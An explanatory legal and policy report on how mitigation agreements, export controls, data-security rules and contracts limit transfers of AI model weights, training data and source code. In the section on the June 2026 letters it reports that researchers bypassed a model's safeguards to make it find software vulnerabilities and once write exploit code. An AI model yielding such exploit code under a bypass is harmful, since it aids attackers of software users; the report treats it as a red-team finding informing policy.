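# Enforcing Limits on the Transfer of AI Model Weights, Training Data and Source Code Through Corporate Agreements

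## What these agreements are and what they try to hold back

A mitigation agreement binds companies to conditions they accept so that a government will allow a deal that would otherwise raise a national security risk. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments and enforces US mitigation agreements. Other instruments, such as export licenses and ordinary commercial contracts, can carry similar restrictions.

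In the simplest case, a foreign fund offers to buy a tenth of an American company that trains large AI models. The company wants cash and the fund wants shares that will rise in value, and neither goal requires the fund to have a copy of the models. American officials still worry that the fund could get one, because a part-owner may get a board seat, internal reports and regular contact with the engineers. So the fund promises the government in writing that it will never receive the models' "weights", the company promises never to hand them over, and the sale goes ahead. How much the promise holds back depends on what weights are and what else the fund can still get from the company.

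### Weights, training data and source code

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer feeds data to a network of adjustable numbers and corrects them repeatedly until the outputs improve. The finished numbers are stored in ordinary computer files. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to the model card for *Kimi K3*. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight. The files fit on one portable drive, and a one-gigabit office line could transfer them in about three and a half hours.

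Most people who use a model don't need its weights file, as the research organization RAND (2024) points out. They send a question to the developer's server and get an answer back. The fund in the example could therefore use the company's models every day, as any customer does, and keep its promise. If the fund did get the file, RAND says it would need only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network, which the fund might work out from the structure of the weights. The computing power needed can be substantial. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips for Kimi K3. But the fund would have avoided the whole expense of training, and the developer could no longer see or restrict what anyone did with the model.

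Training data is the text, images, code, user records and human feedback from which a model learns. Developers keep it in large storage systems that feed the training computers, and the staff who collect, clean and load it need access. Much of it isn't secret, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. This is one reason RAND considers training data harder to secure than weights. A promise to withhold a scraped copy of the public web restricts very little, since the fund can scrape the web too. Withholding the company's own user records and the ratings it paid people to write restricts much more, because nobody else has them.

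A recipient of training data still needs training code, chips and engineers to build a model from it. User records, however, can do damage without any of these. An intelligence service, for example, could search them for people of interest. The national security considerations in CFIUS's annual report for 2025 include a business's access to sensitive data about Americans, such as health or biological data, that someone could exploit.

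Source code means the human-readable programs that train, run and surround a model. It is far smaller than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mentions custom training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines. At forty characters a line, fifty thousand lines come to two megabytes, and the Kimi K3 file is nearly 800,000 times larger. Code is also much more widely spread than weights, across developers' hard drives, documentation and collaboration tools. Engineers have to read and change it to do their jobs, and they remember the ideas in it. Experts at a workshop held by the same researchers said that some of the field's most valuable ideas, including the attention mechanism behind today's language models, are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. It is unclear whether a ban on transferring "source code" would cover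 a conversation.

With only the code, the fund could not run the company's existing model. But if it had the chips, the data and the people, it could use the company's methods to train its own models, including later ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weights, which give an adversary a capability it can use at once, from know-how, which gives it the capacity to build more models. The two overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

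The assets are worth more together than separately. With the weights and code, the fund could run the model efficiently and adapt it to new tasks. If it also had the data, it could retrain the model from scratch, change what the model was trained on and start building a successor. The company's remaining advantages over its own shareholder would then be its staff, its chips and its future inventions. An agreement that covers only the weights, as the fund's promise does, would not stop the fund from using the code and data to build that successor.

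### Why a copy is harder to police than a machine

Some conditions in mitigation agreements concern physical things. CFIUS's list of measures from 2025, for example, includes keeping certain facilities and equipment only in the United States, which an inspector can check by visiting. The same list includes prohibitions on transferring intellectual property, trade secrets or technical information, which are not open to inspection in this way because compliance means that no transfer took place.

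If the fund shipped a machine abroad, someone would notice it missing from the factory floor, but if it copied the weights, the originals would still be on the company's servers and the models would run as before. Copying takes a drive and a few hours. Undoing the transfer is even harder than noticing it. A borrower who returns a machine no longer has it, but the fund could return a drive, wipe another in front of witnesses, sign a certificate of deletion and still have a copy in another building. Inspectors can search only the places they know about and can enter, so they can find a forbidden copy but can never show that none exists.

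By 2024, RAND's researchers had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers also lose control of weights once they publish them.

The owner of a model can end access to it when the model is offered as a service, but not when the file is already on foreign servers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Most of the world lost access to both, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

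Whoever polices the fund's promise should therefore monitor what leaves the company rather than search for copies abroad. RAND expects the size of frontier models, which occupy terabytes, to make unauthorized copying of their weights easier to monitor or prevent. Source code lacks this advantage, because two megabytes of it would go unnoticed in any office's normal network traffic.

### The parties and the bargain

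The American company and the foreign investor sign these agreements with government agencies. CFIUS has nine member agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy. Since 2019, the Treasury has designated itself and at least one other member to monitor whether the companies comply with each agreement. These agencies were monitoring 234 agreements at the end of 2025, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*.

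The companies get permission and some certainty. CFIUS and the President will generally leave a cleared deal alone, a protection called a safe harbor, unless the parties misstated something material or materially violated the agreement. The government gets conditions that it could not otherwise impose on a private business, and they also bind the parties' successors. The President's power to suspend or prohibit the deal gives the government leverage in the negotiation, and Congress exempted that decision from judicial review. In 2025 the parties to seven notified deals abandoned their deals, either because CFIUS could find no conditions that would resolve the risk or because the parties did not accept the ones it proposed.

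The company's interests mostly match the government's, since an AI developer has strong commercial reasons not to give its weights to an outsider. This is less true as the investor's share grows, because an investor that controls the board can decide what the company's interests are. In such cases, CFIUS sometimes requires the investor to be wholly passive, with a proxy holder or voting trustee exercising its rights. More often, the agreement requires a security officer who runs compliance day to day, or a security director on the board. CFIUS expects them to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest of the United States.

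An agreement may also require a third-party monitor, an independent firm that checks compliance and reports to the government. The congressional audit office, GAO, examined 19 agreements for *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) and found that eight required outside monitors or auditors, though it warned against generalizing from so small a sample. The company hires and pays the firm, and the monitoring agencies can approve or reject its choice. This saves public money but creates an obvious conflict of interest, because the monitor depends on the company for its fee. Congress addressed part of the conflict in 50 U.S.C. § 4565(l)(6)(E), which requires CFIUS to ensure that the monitor owes the parties no fiduciary duty, meaning no legal obligation to put their interests first.

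GAO found that these agreements usually have no end date, although the law requires officials to review them periodically and end those that a threat no longer justifies. This matters for AI because the things being protected can lose value at very different rates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A training method that is secret today may be worth little in three years, while user records about living people keep their value far longer.

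### What the statute requires

Section 4565(l)(3)(C) contains the legal tests. CFIUS may not enter into an agreement unless it determines that the agreement "resolves the national security concerns posed by the transaction". In deciding, it must consider whether the terms are "reasonably calculated" to do three things:

- be effective;
- allow compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way";
- enable effective monitoring of compliance and enforcement of the terms.

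On a close reading, only the first determination is an absolute condition, while CFIUS only has to weigh the items on the list. CFIUS takes a stricter view in its public summary. It treats all of them as findings it must make before using the power, and adds that other laws must be inadequate to deal with the risk. Either way, officials make a forecast when they sign, since "reasonably calculated" does not mean the terms will work and "appropriately" allows for less than proof.

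On its own, the fund's promise does badly on these tests. It may not be effective, because it covers the weights but not the code. It is also barely verifiable, for the reasons already given about copies, and monitors would have to work on the fund's premises, possibly in a country where American officials have no right of entry. The agreement could instead require the company to keep the weights on named servers in the United States, limit access to listed employees, and log every large outgoing transfer. These duties serve the same aim, and a monitor can check each of them at the company.

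The power is also limited to risk that "arises as a result of" the deal. The agreement does not bind a hacker with no connection to the fund, or a rival that studies the model's public answers, because neither has signed it.

### Promises, technical controls and penalties

An agreement's wording determines whether anyone can later show a breach. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a writer whose team negotiated CFIUS agreements, applies the statutory tests to the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed in 2026. In the accord, the companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. The writer argues that a government lawyer would replace such wording with "will" or "shall" in a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove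 a statement about what companies "believe" they "should" do false. Evidence could show a breach of a clause such as "The investor shall not receive model weights", but the government would still have to obtain that evidence.

A technical control makes a forbidden act difficult or leaves a record of it. CFIUS's measures from 2025 include segregated computer networks and restrictions on who may use certain systems. If the machines that hold the weights have no connection to any network the fund can use, a careless or sympathetic engineer cannot simply send the fund the file. CFIUS tells companies that their controls should be "operational and measurable", so a written policy alone is not enough. But unless a company has also promised to maintain a control, it may lawfully change it at any time.

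The statute provides for civil penalties after an agreement is breached. CFIUS can also demand a plan to repair the failure, require the offender to submit new deals for review for five years, ask a court for an injunction, or reopen the original deal, which could end with the President ordering the investor to sell. None of these measures retrieves a copied file. The threat of a forced sale may be enough to deter a fund that bought a tenth of the company to make money. A fund acting for a government that wants the model might accept losing its shares in exchange for the file, and would be even less deterred if it did not expect to be caught.

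## Choosing the legal instrument

The choice of instrument depends mostly on what the foreign party will receive, and a single deal can need several instruments. The fund in the example is buying shares, so its promise belongs in a CFIUS agreement. If the same fund asked to license a copy of the weights, CFIUS would usually lack jurisdiction, because a license is not an investment, and export controls would determine whether the weights could be transferred. If it only wanted to use the models over the internet, an ordinary service contract would normally be enough. If it wanted the company's user records, a Justice Department rule might forbid the sale.

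### CFIUS agreements

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. A 2018 law extended its reach to smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, provided the investor gets a board or observer seat, a role in important decisions, or access to technical information that isn't public. A 10% stake in an AI developer would probably be covered if it came with a board seat. It might not be if the investor got only an ordinary shareholder's vote and dividend, and CFIUS then couldn't impose conditions on the deal.

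Where CFIUS has jurisdiction, its agreements are the most flexible instrument, because a single agreement can cover a company's servers, staff, directors and products, usually with no end date. Their main limit is that each is tied to a particular deal. A developer could sell shares to a foreign fund this year under strict conditions on its model weights, then license those weights to an unrelated foreign customer next year, and the agreement might not cover the license.

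### The retreat from open-ended agreements

CFIUS now signs far fewer mitigation agreements. In 2022 it closed 23 percent of notices, its full-length filings, with such an agreement. According to National Law Review, the share was 21 percent in 2023, 9.6 percent in 2024 and about 7 percent in 2025, when CFIUS concluded 15 agreements. President Trump made the shift away from them official in February 2025 with a memorandum called the America First Investment Policy. It directs agencies to stop using complex, open-ended agreements and to prefer "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*.

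The policy does not explain most of the fall, which came in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The 2024 and 2025 percentages are also not directly comparable, because the 2024 figure counts each deal once and the 2025 figure includes refiled notices. Without the 37 notices that parties refiled during 2025, that year's share is nearly 9 percent, little changed from 2024. A&O Shearman uses a broader count of all notices on which CFIUS required measures or imposed conditions, and finds 25 in 2025, or 12 percent, about the same as in 2024.

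Supervision changed more, with officials making 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79, although the number of agreements they monitored fell by only eight. They found some non-compliance on those visits but apparently imposed no penalties. A six-week government shutdown may explain part of the drop in visits.

Part of the argument for finite agreements is cost. A company that must pay a monitor and a security officer indefinitely will offer a foreign investor worse terms or look for a different investor. Agencies with more than two hundred agreements can't watch each one closely. A finished action is also easier to check. If the developer sells its defense unit before the fund invests, an official only has to confirm the sale once.

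AI developers train new models every few months, so a deletion or network separation completed in 2026 does not protect weights created in 2027. Someone also has to keep the networks separate. If CFIUS will not accept lasting duties, it must either clear a deal involving an AI developer without them or block it.

The fund could give up its board seat and its right to technical reports before the sale closes. This one-time step would have a lasting effect because the fund would need the company's consent to get them back, and acquiring such rights later could bring it before CFIUS again. For a small investor who wants only a return, this seems better than years of monitoring. It would not work for a buyer who will run the company.

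### Defense contractors under foreign ownership

An American company that wants classified contracts needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The agency asks whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information, even if it has never used that power. Officials call this foreign ownership, control or influence. The regulations at 32 CFR part 117 offer a series of remedies, which become more severe as the foreign stake grows:

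- If a foreign shareholder can't appoint a director, a board resolution that excludes it from classified information may be enough.
- If it has a board seat but not control, the company signs a security control agreement.
- If it controls the company, a special security agreement lets it keep a director, but cleared American outside directors must outnumber its representatives. Access to the most sensitive categories of secrets can require a separate government finding.
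- Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, cleared American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares, and the owner keeps little beyond the profits and a say in major events such as a sale.

These agreements bind the company, the foreign owner and the directors as long as the company has both the foreign stake and the clearance. They typically come with one plan for controlling technology and another for emails, calls and shared networks between the company and its owner. The agency reviews compliance every year and can invalidate the clearance, which stops new classified work. For a contractor that depends on such work, this is a stronger threat than most fines.

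The threat of losing a security clearance does not deter an AI developer that does no classified work. Even at a cleared company, the arrangement protects classified and export-controlled information, which may not include the weights of a commercial model. In 2019 Congress told the Defense Department to extend ownership checks to contractors with awards above $5 million, including awards for unclassified work, which would cover more of the companies that sell ordinary software to the military.

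### Export licenses and their conditions

Export controls apply to an item regardless of who owns the company that holds it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a license when the item is on the control list for its destination, when the rules bar the recipient or the intended use, or when BIS has told that company it needs one. Emailing a file abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export," which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

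Export law can govern which of the developer's own engineers may open a file, which a CFIUS agreement with the fund might not cover. BIS can also attach conditions to a license, such as named users, security measures and regular reports, and the license holder must pass these conditions on to the recipient. Licenses usually last four years. BIS agents investigate breaches and the Justice Department prosecutes the criminal ones.

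Published technology is exempt, so the controls do not apply to a model whose weights anyone may download. BIS also cannot impose license conditions on an item that needs no license.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

Until June 2026, Commerce had never applied these rules to the use of an AI model. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most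 powerful AI* (2026).

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get an individual license before exporting, re-exporting or transferring within a foreign country either of two models. The requirement covered every destination and every "foreign person" wherever located, and it included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times carried its report, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

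Under this order, an American citizen in Ohio could still lawfully use Fable 5, but a customer in London, a Canadian student in Boston or a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night and left its other models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique had turned up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

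Access came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under restriction.

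On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases and also stops more harmless requests.

In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. This is close to a mitigation agreement, because the government gives permission in return for commitments and can withdraw it. However, it lacks the legal tests that CFIUS must apply before signing such an agreement, and no public account mentions an outside monitor.

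#### Whether use of a model is an export

The legal basis of the June 12 letter is doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a worldwide requirement covering every foreigner, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out on Mondaq. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

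Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the argument in more detail. A Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or code. The regulations do not treat a foreign national's access to object code (the machine-readable form of a program) as a deemed export, even though a determined person can work backward from it to the source. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but BIS has said that potential access alone does not release a technology. The essay accepts, however, that letting a foreign employee handle the weights themselves probably is a release.

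Export law's authority is therefore strongest when someone hands over the file. The letter had its greatest effect on hundreds of millions of people who would never have received the file, which is where its authority was weakest. No court ruled on that authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned.

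The BIS under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications get, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now know that if they stay outside the voluntary testing program Trump set up in June, BIS has tools to limit the spread of models. Commerce had already used private letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, as Just Security notes. The letters appeal to a government that wants to act quickly, but a company that receives one gets no hearing first, no published standard to meet and no end date.

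### The November 2026 rule and what remains of the controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, 4E091, to the control list. The rule would have required a license to send such weights almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but left the text in the regulations. According to National Law Review, GAO concluded a year later that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. On November 19, 2026, BIS deleted the entry, along with a companion provision that had extended US control to weights trained abroad on American chips.

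The rule that deleted them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mainly about chips. Companies headquartered in China could not buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. Exporters now need a license to ship such chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the facility will give companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

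Much of the rule's effect will come through sales contracts. An exporter has to find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data center can't or won't answer, BIS will presume the exporter knew of the forbidden use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the exporter must also tell the buyer that serving such customers later would require a new license. A careful seller will put both points in the contract and ask for a right to audit.

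The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company two years after buying them, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt if the parties report them.

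The question of authority from June also arises here, in a milder form. Chips are plainly controlled goods, and BIS can attach conditions to their shipment. Its claim over a foreign operator that only changes customers is more contestable, because BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly disbelieves that reading.

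For weights, the following export controls are left:

- The general bans still apply to unpublished weights that count as technology under the regulations. A company may not knowingly send them to blacklisted recipients where the listing requires a license, or for prohibited uses such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries.
- BIS can still send a private letter that requires one company to get a license, as it did with Anthropic.
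- Chip sales can carry conditions about weights. In January 2026 Commerce agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, subject to nine certifications. These include commitments by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on the chips. The provision is not among those that National Law Review (2026) lists as removed in November.
- Models built for weapons may fall under the State Department's separate rules on defense technology.

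The Commerce list no longer has an entry specifically for the weights of powerful commercial models. Unless one of the restrictions above applies, an American developer could probably sell its weights to a foreign company without a license. The deletion also removes one reason a foreign investment in an AI developer could require a CFIUS filing, because CFIUS's definition of critical technology draws on the same list. A filing may still be required because of the developer's other technology or its user data.

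### The Justice Department's data security rule

Personal data is subject to separate, stricter rules. Since April 2025, 28 CFR part 202 has restricted transactions that would give certain foreign parties access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Covered parties include companies based there, companies at least half owned by those companies, and people who work for either. Data counts as bulk when it covers more than 100 people for human genomes, 10,000 for health or financial records, or 100,000 for ordinary identifiers such as linked names and device numbers. The rule also covers any amount of certain data about government personnel and sensitive sites. It still applies if names are removed or the records are encrypted.

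The rule has three levels:

1. An American company may not sell or license covered data to a party from a country of concern. It may not give such a party access to bulk genomic and similar biological data under any kind of contract.
2. It may hire such a party as a vendor or employee, or take its investment, if it first meets security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These include access controls, logging and measures such as masking or encryption that keep the other party from seeing usable data. Wholly passive investments are exempt.
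3. It may sell the data to a buyer from any other country, but the contract must forbid the buyer to resell it to a country of concern or a covered party. The seller must report known or suspected breaches of this clause within 14 days.

If the fund in the example were majority-owned by a Chinese company and its stake gave it access to the developer's health records, the deal would fall at the second level. A Gulf fund's purchase of the records would usually fall at the third. The rule applies whether or not the funds agree to it, and it has no expiry date. The Justice Department's National Security Division enforces it through audits, record-keeping duties and civil or criminal penalties. Where CFIUS has imposed its own data conditions on an investment, it can exempt that deal from the rule to avoid overlap.

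The resale clause is the weak point. The department can punish an American seller that omits it, but has much less power over a broker abroad who signs it and resells anyway. The seller may never learn of the resale.

The rule doesn't cover source code or weights in themselves, because it applies to data about people and excludes trade secrets that don't relate to an individual. However, one of its examples resembles a transfer of weights. The American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern licenses an algorithm trained on bulk personal identifiers, knowing that the algorithm can reveal them, and passes it to the parent so that the parent can get the data. The rule treats this as prohibited evasion, so it may also restrict the transfer of a model that can recite its users' records.

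### Government-backed assurances: Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. CFIUS had no role because an American company was investing in a foreign one. The deal raised concerns that advanced chips and models placed in the Emirates might reach China, with which G42 had had business ties. Microsoft and G42 gave assurances to the US and UAE governments in what Microsoft called a first-of-its-kind binding agreement, but did not publish the text when they announced it.

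Smith described some of the terms to Reuters the following month. G42 would have to know who its customers were and what they did with the technology. A breach could bring financial penalties through arbitration in London, which would avoid relying on Emirati courts. Smith said Microsoft was considering protecting model weights in a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area of a data center with its own entry restrictions, because there was not yet a good way to keep weights encrypted while a model was running.

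An assurance of this kind binds a foreign company directly, which CFIUS does only when that company invests in the United States. It can cover both security and customers, for as long as the parties agree. Its force comes largely from export licensing, since advanced chips for the Emirates need American permission. The November rule kept that requirement, except for deals that involve only preapproved entities. If Washington stopped requiring licenses, G42 would still face arbitration, but the government would lose its easiest way of responding to a breach. Outsiders haven't read the assurance, so they can't judge it, and an assurance that covers Microsoft's technology does not govern what G42 gets from anyone else.

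### Ordinary licenses and cloud contracts

Most foreign customers of AI companies never deal with a government. They accept terms of service or sign a license that may forbid copying, reverse engineering, resale, use in certain countries, or use of the outputs to train a competing model. The parties can agree to almost any lawful restriction and decide how long it lasts, and confidentiality duties often continue after the contract ends. The terms bind only the parties, and a court or arbitrator enforces them, usually after the owner has found the breach, paid for lawyers and shown some loss.

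A contract's effect depends heavily on whether the customer receives a copy of the model. If the customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer can't cut off access by closing an account and may have to rely on locked hardware or audits. Contracts also support trade secret claims. American law protects a secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it, and a signed restriction is evidence of those measures.

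Public orders override private terms, as when Anthropic's customers lost access they had paid for in June 2026. A contract also gives the state no right to be told of a breach, so a developer that wants to avoid embarrassment can settle quietly. This hardly matters for a chatbot subscription, but a private contract seems too weak on its own for the weights of a model with serious military uses.

### Outbound investment and the controls of other countries

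CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States. A separate Treasury program covers American investment in Chinese technology companies. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October, would put that program on the statutory basis Congress provided in December 2025. The regulations would require Americans to report some investments and prohibit others. Comments are due on December 7. The existing program has drawn about 100 notifications in 21 months. It aims partly at the "intangible benefits" that come with American investment, such as management help and contacts, but its rules only prohibit investments or require investors to report them. They do not set terms for handling weights or code.

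Britain can intervene in some deals where CFIUS could not. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review acquisitions of assets as well as companies, and the Act's examples of assets include source code, algorithms and databases. The first deal they blocked, in July 2022, was a license that would have let a Beijing company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology. Ministers can also allow a deal on conditions, and their orders last until they change or revoke them. If nobody notified them of a deal, they can generally call it in for review up to five years after it happened. Like CFIUS, they can act only on an acquisition, so other laws have to cover an engineer who leaves and remembers the code.

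China's Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. In August 2020, the ministry added recommendation algorithms of the type TikTok uses. China has also used its powers over investment to restrict technology leaving the country.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders. China's Ministry of Commerce opened a review in January 2026. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, even though Manus had moved its base to Singapore.

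### Matching the situation to the instrument

| Situation | Instrument to start with | Who enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign investor buys control of a US AI developer, or a stake with a board seat or technical access | CFIUS agreement | CFIUS and its monitoring agencies | Customers and licensees outside the deal |
| A foreign-owned company wants classified US contracts | Security control, special security or proxy agreement, or voting trust | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Commercial weights that are neither classified nor export-controlled |
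| A developer sends weights or code abroad, or opens them to a foreign engineer in the US | Export license, if the item, recipient or use requires one | BIS and the Justice Department | No listed control on commercial AI weights since November 2026 |
| Officials want to stop foreign access to a particular model at once | Private Commerce letter requiring a license | BIS | Doubtful authority over remote use |
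| A Chinese company rents American chips in a third country | License and customer checks under the November 2026 rule | BIS | Use below the threshold, or hidden ownership |
| A vendor, employee or investor from a country of concern would see bulk US personal data | Justice Department security requirements | Justice Department | Weights and code |
| A US company sells bulk personal data to a buyer in another foreign country | Mandatory clause against resale | Justice Department, against the seller | A foreign buyer who breaks the clause |
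| A US cloud company builds AI capacity with a foreign partner | Government-backed assurance, plus export licenses for the chips | The governments, and arbitrators | Secret terms, and technology from other suppliers |
| A foreign customer uses a model as a service | Cloud contract | The developer, through the account and the courts | No government role unless another rule applies |
| A US investor funds a Chinese AI company | Outbound investment rules | Treasury | Technology passed on without an investment |
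| A foreign buyer acquires a British AI company, or licenses its code | UK investment order | UK ministers | Know-how that leaves without an acquisition |
| A foreign buyer wants an AI company with Chinese roots | Chinese export license and investment review | Ministry of Commerce and state planning agency | Knowledge already shared |

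## Writing the restriction

The fund in the example promised never to receive the company's "model weights". If it later gets a compressed copy of the model, or a copy saved two weeks before training finished, its lawyers could argue that the promise doesn't cover that file. The drafter has to decide beforehand which files count as model weights and what "receive" covers.

The most detailed official definition of weights comes from export control entry 4E091, which BIS wrote in January 2025, never enforced and deleted in November 2026. A contract drafter can still borrow from it and learn from its gaps.

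### How BIS defined weights

The entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered the "parameters" of any AI model whose training took 10²⁶ or more "operations". The Bureau defined parameters as any values a model learns during training. Operations are the calculations required for training, including later fine-tuning but not data collection.

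10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need nearly four months to perform that many. BIS also showed how to count operations. In a simple network, each piece of training data requires about six operations per weight, two to produce an output and four to work out the correction. If every weight in a trillion-weight model is used on every piece of text, training reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces.

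BIS chose this measure because it tracks a model's abilities fairly well, and because developers set a computing budget before training starts, so a company would know early whether the control would apply. But training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, as one estimate found for 2012 to 2023, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take an eighth of that by January 2027. An equally capable new model would then be well outside the entry.

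There were three main exemptions:

- BIS did not control weights that a developer had published.
- It did not control a closed model that took less training than someone would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if a better one was free.
- It did not control a model built on published weights unless the extra training exceeded an allowance. The allowance was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the matching effort in the previous exemption, whichever was higher.

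The allowance is easy to get wrong. BIS's own introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq gives 10²⁵ or 10 percent. The note attached to the entry is the binding text, and it has the higher figures.

Suppose a company downloads the best open-weight model available, which took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and trains it further. Suppose also that matching that model from scratch would take the same number of operations. A quarter of that is 2 × 10²⁵, which is less than the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the fixed figure becomes the allowance.

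| Extra training | Total | Effort to match the best open model | Allowance | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes, unless a license exception applied |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |

Using the figure from BIS's introduction, the company in the top row would have needed a license. The companies in the middle and bottom rows have the same model, but the bottom company's position changed because an unrelated party published a better model.

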